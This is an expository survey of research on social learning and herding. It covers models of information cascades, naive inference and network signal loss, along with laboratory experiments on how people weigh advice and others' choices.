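In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) ask whether a planner could make learning efficient when α is 1 or more. The planner sees all the choices and decides what to tell each new person about them. Hiding some of the history can help. In their example, nearly all signals are right two times in three, and a very small share of signals prove the state. If everyone sees all earlier choices, people follow the first person until somebody has proof, and the first person is wrong about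 1/3 of the time. If the planner hides the first choice from the second person, the third person sees two independent choices, and the probability of a wrong herd falls to about 7/27, or 26 percent.

But no policy of this kind can make the average number of mistakes finite. The more the planner tells people, the less their choices reveal about their own signals, because they rely on what he tells them. If he tells them less, they make more mistakes.

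The planner can also pay people to go against the herd. Suppose a right choice is worth 1 to the person who makes it, and the planner offers 0.9 to anyone who makes the unpopular choice. A person would then make the unpopular choice whenever she thought it had more than a 5 percent chance of being right. She would follow the herd only if she were at least 95 percent sure it was right, so her decision to follow it would carry more information than usual.

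Brandl and colleagues prove that for payments to make learning efficient, the planner must keep making offers arbitrarily close to 1. The total he offers is therefore infinite, but the total he pays can be as small as he likes, even if everyone sees the whole history. He needs to make large offers only when the herd is very likely to be right, and hardly anyone then has strong enough evidence to accept. The plan works only if people believe that he would pay all of them.

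### Underrating other people

People who underestimate others' evidence also reveal more of their own. Arieli and colleagues model people who interpret their own signals correctly but are wrong about how often others receive very strong signals. A higher exponent means that these signals are rarer. The true exponent is α, but everyone believes that other people's exponent is β. People are *condescending* if β is larger than α, because they then underestimate how often others receive very strong signals.

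If β differs from α, learning is efficient exactly when β is between α and α + 1. These limits come from how often someone breaks a run of *n* identical choices. People who assume β break away when their private belief in the popular choice is below a level that shrinks like *n*^(−1/β). The chance of such a belief is that level to the power α if the run is wrong, and to the power α + 1 if it is right. A run can last forever only if these chances have a finite sum over all *n*.

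| Exponent people believe in (true exponent 1) | Chance of breaking a wrong run | Chance of breaking a right run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | *n*^(−2) | *n*^(−4) | Wrong herds can last forever |
| 1 | *n*^(−1) | *n*^(−2) | All herds end up right, but the average number of mistakes is infinite |
| 1.5 | *n*^(−2/3) | *n*^(−4/3) | All herds end up right, and the average number of mistakes is finite |
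| 2 | *n*^(−1/2) | *n*^(−1) | No herd lasts, right or wrong |

The chances in the table omit constant factors. The mildly condescending people in the third row break wrong runs much sooner than people with correct beliefs would, but right runs can still last.

Each condescending person would be right more often if she corrected her own beliefs, because she would make better use of the earlier choices. Later people and outside observers benefit from her mistake. The benefit disappears if people underrate others too much, and if they overrate others even slightly, they can herd permanently on the wrong choice.

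### Signals lost through shared predecessors

All these delays arise because choices reveal only part of what people believe. *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) shows that learning can be just as slow when people report their exact beliefs but don't see everyone who came before. In the paper's model, each person receives a normally distributed signal, sees the beliefs of some earlier people and acts once. The paper measures each person's knowledge by the number of independent signals that would make her equally accurate.

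Suppose that people come in generations of 100, and each person sees the beliefs of everyone in the generation just before them, but nobody earlier. A person in the second generation sees 100 independent beliefs and has her own signal, so her belief is based on 101 signals. A person in the third generation then sees 100 reports, each based on the same 100 first-generation signals plus one signal of the reporter's own.

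If she could see the first generation's beliefs, she could subtract them and recover every signal. Since she can't, the best she can do is weight the second generation's reports equally. In the average of their log-odds, each first-generation signal has a weight of 1 and each second-generation signal has a weight of 1/100. If we measure each signal's average contribution and its variance in units of 1, the average has a mean of 101 and a variance of 100 + 1/100. It is therefore worth

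101²/100.01 = 102.0 signals.

Including her own signal, she has as much information as 103 signals would provide, out of a possible 201. The second generation's hundred new signals have added about as much as two independent signals would have added to the first generation's signals alone.

The loss continues in every later generation. Dasaratha and He prove that from the third generation on, each generation knows at most three signals' worth more than the one before. In the long run, with *K* people in each generation, the gain is

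2 − 1/*K* signals per generation.

With one person per generation, no information is lost. With ten people, each generation adds 1.9 signals' worth of information out of 10, and with a hundred it adds 1.99 out of 100. Everyone still learns the state eventually, but when generations have a hundred people, someone in the twentieth knows at most 155 signals' worth, although 1,901 signals have occurred, including her own.

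Seeing more people isn't always an improvement. Suppose that everyone sees *d* people from the previous generation, and that any two members of a generation see *c* people in common. The long-run gain per generation is then

1 + (*d*² − *d*)/(*d*² − *d* + *c*)

signals, as long as each person sees at least two others. It rises with *d* but falls with *c*, and it never exceeds two. In generations of three, for example, people might each see two members of the previous generation, with one in common, or they might all see all three. The gain is 1.67 signals in both cases, because the extra overlap exactly cancels the benefit of the extra report.

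As with groupthink, people could have passed the information on by behaving differently. Dasaratha and He show that in such networks, if a chain of observation connects all positions, people could pass on nearly *K* signals per generation by weighting reports differently. They would then have to report something other than their own best estimate.

Dasaratha and He find that an organisation can benefit greatly when senior members tell newcomers their original signals as well as their conclusions. Separating some employees into groups that don't communicate can help the executives who hear from all of them, because the groups' reports then have less in common, though the employees themselves learn less.

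## How people combine advice in experiments

The models in the previous sections assume that people either interpret evidence perfectly or make one specific kind of mistake. Experiments can test this assumption because researchers know what evidence each participant has seen and can work out the best response to it.

### Pairs who discuss what they saw

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays of six striped patches. One display had a patch with slightly higher contrast than the others, and each person first decided alone which display contained it. If the two disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer.

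Suppose a person sees the true difference in contrast, *d*, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. She is then right with probability Φ(*d*/σ), and her *sensitivity*, *s*, is proportional to 1/σ. In the model that fitted the data best, the two people share only how confident they are. Each person's confidence depends on *x*/σ, where *x* is the difference she saw, positive if it favoured the second display and negative if it favoured the first. The pair adds the two values and follows the sign of the total. The total has mean *d*/σ₁ + *d*/σ₂ and variance 2, so the pair is right with probability

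Φ((*d*/σ₁ + *d*/σ₂)/√2).

The pair is therefore as accurate as a single person with sensitivity

*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

If the first person is the better one, the pair beats her when (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 > *s*₁, which means

*s*₂ > (√2 − 1)*s*₁ ≈ 0.41*s*₁.

Below that level, the pair does worse than its better member would alone, because noise gives both people equally strong false impressions and the pair trusts their confidence equally. A pair who knew their sensitivities could avoid this by multiplying each person's value by that person's sensitivity before adding. Their joint sensitivity would then be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is always higher than the better member's.

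| Weaker member's sensitivity | Toss a coin when they disagree | Add confidence equally | Weight confidence by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.03 |

(All figures are multiples of the better member's sensitivity.)

In the first experiment, with 15 pairs whose members were fairly similar, the pairs were significantly more sensitive than their better members. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to one or both people's displays. Pairs still gained when both members had the same amount of noise, but showed no reliable gain when only one had it. When the weaker member had less than 40 percent of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than the stronger member alone, as the model predicts. However, the participants had little chance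 to learn when to discount each other, because they didn't know about the noise and it changed at random from trial to trial. A pair who knew that one of them had poor eyesight might do better.

Two further experiments tested where the gain came from. In the first, fourteen pairs saw each other's choices and learned the right answers but could not talk, and they did no better than the better member of each pair. In the second, eleven pairs could talk but never learned the right answers, and they gained about as much as the model predicts. This fits the earlier result that a second informant becomes useful once the first reveals how sure she is.

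People may not need to discuss their answers if researchers can measure confidence directly. Bownds (2012) describes work by Koriat, who reproduced the gain without any interaction by taking the more confident person's answer. In the model above, this gives the same answer as adding the two values, because the sum always has the sign of the value with the larger magnitude.

### When people follow the herd

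In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) credit Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt with the first experiment to document information cascades, in 1997. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues describe the usual task in *Social information use and social information waste*. The experimenter secretly picks one of two urns, which contain balls of two colours in different proportions. Participants take turns seeing one ball from the chosen urn and guessing which urn it is, knowing all the earlier guesses. In the simplest version, a cascade should start once the first two guesses agree.

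Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people. For each combination of earlier guesses and private signal, he calculated how often the private signal was wrong. People should go against their own signal whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right, but the average person did so only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. Someone whose signal had a 60 percent chance of being wrong would typically still follow it, and be right 40 percent of the time instead of 60. Hanson, in *The Wisdom Of Others*, quotes these results and suggests that people may avoid copying because it makes them look unsure of their own information.

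In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker (2008) estimated that when people should have followed others, they earned only 53 percent of what they could have, barely more than they would have earned by guessing at random. People did better when all the earlier guesses agreed. According to Weizsäcker's web appendix, early participants in such runs mostly followed their own signals, but later ones learned fairly quickly from the others.

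Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. The participants knew the true proportions of balls in the urns, but Weizsäcker estimated the value of a signal from the balls that people happened to draw. In four of the experiments, this made it look as if the first person could gain by going against her own signal, which is impossible. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also applied the method to simulated players who judged the evidence correctly but chose with some random error, and it made these players look reluctant to follow others.

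They repeated the analysis with the true proportions, using 30,683 decisions, most of them from the same experiments.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that her signal is wrong at which the average person abandons it | 68% | 61% |
| How often people followed others when they should have | 44% | 60% |

People earned 87 percent of what the best choices would have earned them when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have followed their own signals. So people are reluctant to copy, but this costs them much less than Weizsäcker estimated. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also mention one experiment with nearly 20,000 decisions in which the reluctance almost disappeared.

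People can also copy too much. In March and Ziegelmeyer's *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (2018), seven people guessed in turn using signals that were right two times in three, while others watched and made private guesses. Some of the watchers had better signals, which were right six times in seven. The public guesses never revealed more evidence than about two of the weaker signals, which together give odds of 2 × 2 = 4 to 1, or at most 4.9 to 1 after including the prior of 55 percent for one state. The better signal gives odds of 6 to 1, so the watchers who had it should always have followed it. But when the guesses against their signal outnumbered those for it by at least four, the average watcher in this group followed the majority. This group would have done better if they had seen no guesses.

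Watchers whose own signals were right only 57 percent of the time made the opposite mistake. They were only slightly more likely to follow a single opposing guess than their own signal, although the guess was better evidence. So people in this experiment undervalued one or two choices relative to a weak signal, but overvalued a long run of choices relative to a strong one.

### How much weight people give to advice

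Psychologists usually study advice with numerical questions. A participant estimates, say, the height of Mount Everest, sees another person's estimate and then gives a second one. The *weight of advice* is

(second estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate),

which is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. If the adviser is a random member of the same group, there is no reason to expect either person to be better, so the weight should be about 1/2. Morin and colleagues list 40 such experiments, and in every one the weight was below 1/2 in at least one condition. Paying people for accuracy reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Across five types of task, they found 45 studies in which people gave others too little weight and only four in which people gave them too much.

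Underweighting advice may reduce accuracy less than we might expect from these figures. Suppose a participant's estimate and an adviser's have independent errors, each with a variance of 1. If the participant gives the advice a weight of 0.3, her error has a variance of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, compared with 1 if she ignores the advice and 0.5 if she gives it equal weight. She gets 84 percent of the possible improvement. A reluctance to copy can also help people who come later, as condescension does in the models of the previous section.

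Researchers disagree about whether underweighting advice is a bias. Morin and colleagues discuss a model by Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman in which it can be rational. If a person believes she is more reliable than her adviser, she should discount the advice, and their disagreement is itself evidence against the adviser. Morin and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why she would think she is more reliable when neither of them knows much about the question. If most people think they are more reliable than a random member of their own group, many of them must be wrong.

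Participants in urn experiments may also have good reason to give other participants' guesses less weight than an ideal reasoner's, because real people make mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ziegelmeyer and colleagues took account of how people really chose and still found some reluctance to follow others.

Other experiments suggest that people treat evidence differently when it comes from other people. In several studies that Morin and colleagues review, participants learned almost perfectly from the results of their own choices but made poor use of information about other people's. In one, 20 of 55 participants always refused to look at others' choices, although looking was free and would have helped them. Critics of such experiments argue that people bring habits from everyday life, where advice may be mistaken or dishonest. Morin and colleagues conclude that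 no single explanation covers all the findings.

### Advice and observed choices

People seem to trust advice more than the choices they see others make. Kariv and Schotter (2005), in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, designed an experiment in which advice and choices should have been equally informative. A person who wants her successor to be right should advise whatever she would choose herself, so a rational successor would learn the same thing from her advice as from her choice. But participants followed their predecessor's advice more readily than they copied their predecessor's choice. They also behaved more as the theory predicts when they received advice, which made the advice more informative and left participants better off.

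*Trusting and learning from others* reports a similar result from an online experiment with 1,492 people, who were more likely to follow advice immediately than to copy a choice they had observed. The difference depended on trust, as highly paranoid participants were less likely to follow advice. Predicting how people will use a report therefore requires knowing how it reached them as well as its content.

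### Counting the same evidence more than once

People who give others' reports a reasonable total weight can still go wrong by treating those reports as independent. In 2010, Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced a model of this mistake, which they called *naive inference*. Each person in the model believes that everyone before her acted only on a private signal, although they had also watched one another.

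We can calculate the effect if people report exact beliefs and each one hears all the earlier reports. Let *s*ᵢ be the log-likelihood ratio of person *i*'s signal. With even prior odds, naive people report these log-odds:

- Person 1: *s*₁
- Person 2: *s*₂ + *s*₁
- Person 3: *s*₃ + *s*₂ + 2*s*₁
- Person 4: *s*₄ + *s*₃ + 2*s*₂ + 4*s*₁

The third person adds up both earlier reports, so she counts the first signal twice. The fourth person counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times, giving it as much weight as the other nine signals combined.

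If the signals are equally good and normally distributed, the tenth person's belief is only as accurate as three independent signals would make it, since

(256 + 128 + … + 2 + 1 + 1)²/(256² + 128² + … + 2² + 1² + 1²) = 512²/87,382 ≈ 3.

The effective number of informants stays at three however many more people join. If one signal is right 69 percent of the time, the tenth person is right 81 percent of the time, when she could have been right 94 percent. She is nearly always close to certain of her answer. Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, prove that on almost all networks, naive people can herd on a wrong choice because the earliest people have too much influence.

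In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018), each participant saw a private number and had to estimate the sum of everyone's numbers so far, including her own. When people took turns one at a time, the right method was to add their own number to the previous person's entry. About 75 percent did this, and the others' mistakes caused only a small loss.

The task was much harder when people moved four at a time. Let *E*₁ be the sum of the first four entries and *E*₂ the sum of the next four. Each person in the second group has already included all of the first group's numbers, so *E*₂ contains them four times. Someone in the third group should therefore estimate

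own number + *E*₂ − 3*E*₁.

To combine earlier entries correctly, a participant has to subtract the oldest ones. Eyster and colleagues found that participants did this 35 percent of the time when the need for it was clearest and 16 percent of the time overall. Later entries were far too extreme, and on average people would have earned substantially more by ignoring everyone before them.

People make the same mistake in less mathematical settings. If two colleagues recommend a coffee shop but one has only heard about it from the other, the second recommendation adds almost nothing. In *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments in which participants combined their own evidence with the judgments of two others, who could sometimes see each other's judgments. A model that took all judgments at face value described most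 people's inferences better than one that corrected for shared evidence. Fränken and colleagues also simulated learners who corrected for shared evidence but assumed that other people reasoned perfectly too. These learners systematically misinterpreted real people's judgments, so an observer needs to allow for informants' mistakes as well as the links between them.

### When seeing more people makes things worse

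Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested how naive inference affects a larger group. They recruited 1,040 people online and put them in groups of 40. The people in each group guessed one after another, and each had a private signal that was right 69 percent of the time. In half of the 260 groups, each person had a 25 percent chance of seeing each earlier guess, and in the other half the chance was 75 percent.

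More observations should help people who reason perfectly, or at least do them little harm. Dasaratha and He calculate that the last such person in a dense network would be right at least 97 percent of the time. But naive people do worse in dense networks, where early guesses influence more of the later ones.

| | Sparse networks | Dense networks |
|---|---|---|
| Last eight people in the experiment | 77.9% | 73.3% |
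| Last person if everyone is naive | 88.1% | 77.7% |
| Last eight people in a second experiment, where earlier people guessed alone | 68.2% | 72.5% |

Learning from others raised the accuracy of the last eight of 40 people in the sequence by 8.7 percentage points in sparse networks and by 4.1 in dense ones. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. People near the middle did slightly better in dense networks, and average accuracy over all 40 was about the same in both.

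The second experiment, with 624 people, supports the explanation. The first 32 people in each group saw nobody else's guesses, so their guesses were independent. This time, seeing more of those guesses made the last eight people more accurate. Overall accuracy was low because the early participants often misused their own signals. They may have done so because they had answered fewer comprehension questions about the task.

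Participants overcounted other people's guesses but also underused them. In the first experiment, they went against their own signals only 37 percent as often as fully naive people would have. In the last eight positions, people in sparse and dense networks did so about equally often, but they were right 82 percent of the time in sparse networks and 71 percent in dense ones. The guesses they copied were therefore less reliable in dense networks.

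### When copying helps although nobody should need to

In theory, an observer who has seen all the evidence has no reason to copy anyone. Agranov and colleagues tested this with 606 students. At the start of each game, the computer picked an urn of ten balls, in which either six were red or six were green, and participants had 20 rounds to guess the majority colour. Everyone saw one new ball per round. In groups of eight, some participants also saw everybody else's balls, and others saw everybody's earlier guesses as well.

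The guesses contained no new evidence, since anyone could have counted the balls. But people who saw the guesses were right about 5 percentage points more often (standard error 2.8 points), a difference that chance could plausibly explain. The evidence that people copied one another is firmer, because the majority in a group was on average 9.5 points larger when people saw the guesses, with the same standard error.

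The likely explanation is that people miscount, and that different people make different mistakes. After the first round of balls, about 84 percent of participants chose the colour that had come up more often. If their mistakes were independent, the majority of any three people would have chosen it 93 percent of the time. Someone unsure of her count can therefore gain by following the others. Participants copied mostly when the numbers of red and green balls were close. In those cases they chose the more frequent colour 79 percent of the time if they could see other people's guesses and 73 percent if they couldn't.

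Agranov and colleagues reproduce these results with a simple model. Each person responds, with some random error, to the balls she has seen and to the latest guess of one other person, chosen at random. Some copying helps, but if everyone only copied, the group would ignore the evidence. In an earlier experiment, Evdokimov and Garfagnini found no significant difference between pairs who could see each other's guesses and pairs who couldn't, so the benefit may appear only in larger groups.

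Participants who saw their own balls and the group's guesses were right 7.6 percentage points more often than those who saw only their own balls, but 7.8 points less often than those who saw everyone's balls but no guesses. Groups of eight did 6.5 points better than groups of four when people saw everyone's balls and guesses, but the two sizes did about equally well when people saw only their own balls and the group's guesses. This resembles rational groupthink, although that theory describes the very long run and these games lasted 20 rounds.

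### What laboratory tasks leave untested

In most urn experiments, all the informants have equally good signals, and everyone knows how good those signals are. No informant is best, so these experiments can't show whether people know when to follow one expert and when to combine several reports. The members of Bahrami and colleagues' pairs did differ in ability, but it is not yet known whether the 41 percent threshold applies to other kinds of joint decision.

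Participants in these tasks also rarely have a reason to mislead one another. Agranov and colleagues suggest adding a well-informed central source, people who ignore the evidence for ideological reasons when they choose, and informants whose evidence differs in quality. With any of these additions, the observer would have to judge whom to trust as well as how much evidence she has seen.

Finally, the experiments are short and the stakes are small. Dasaratha and He paid 25 cents for each correct guess, and their participants usually finished in under ten minutes without learning whether any guess was right. A patient choosing between doctors, or a manager who hears from the same advisers for years, has more reason to find out who is reliable and who just repeats the others. These experiments do not show how much of the overcounting would remain with higher stakes or longer experience.
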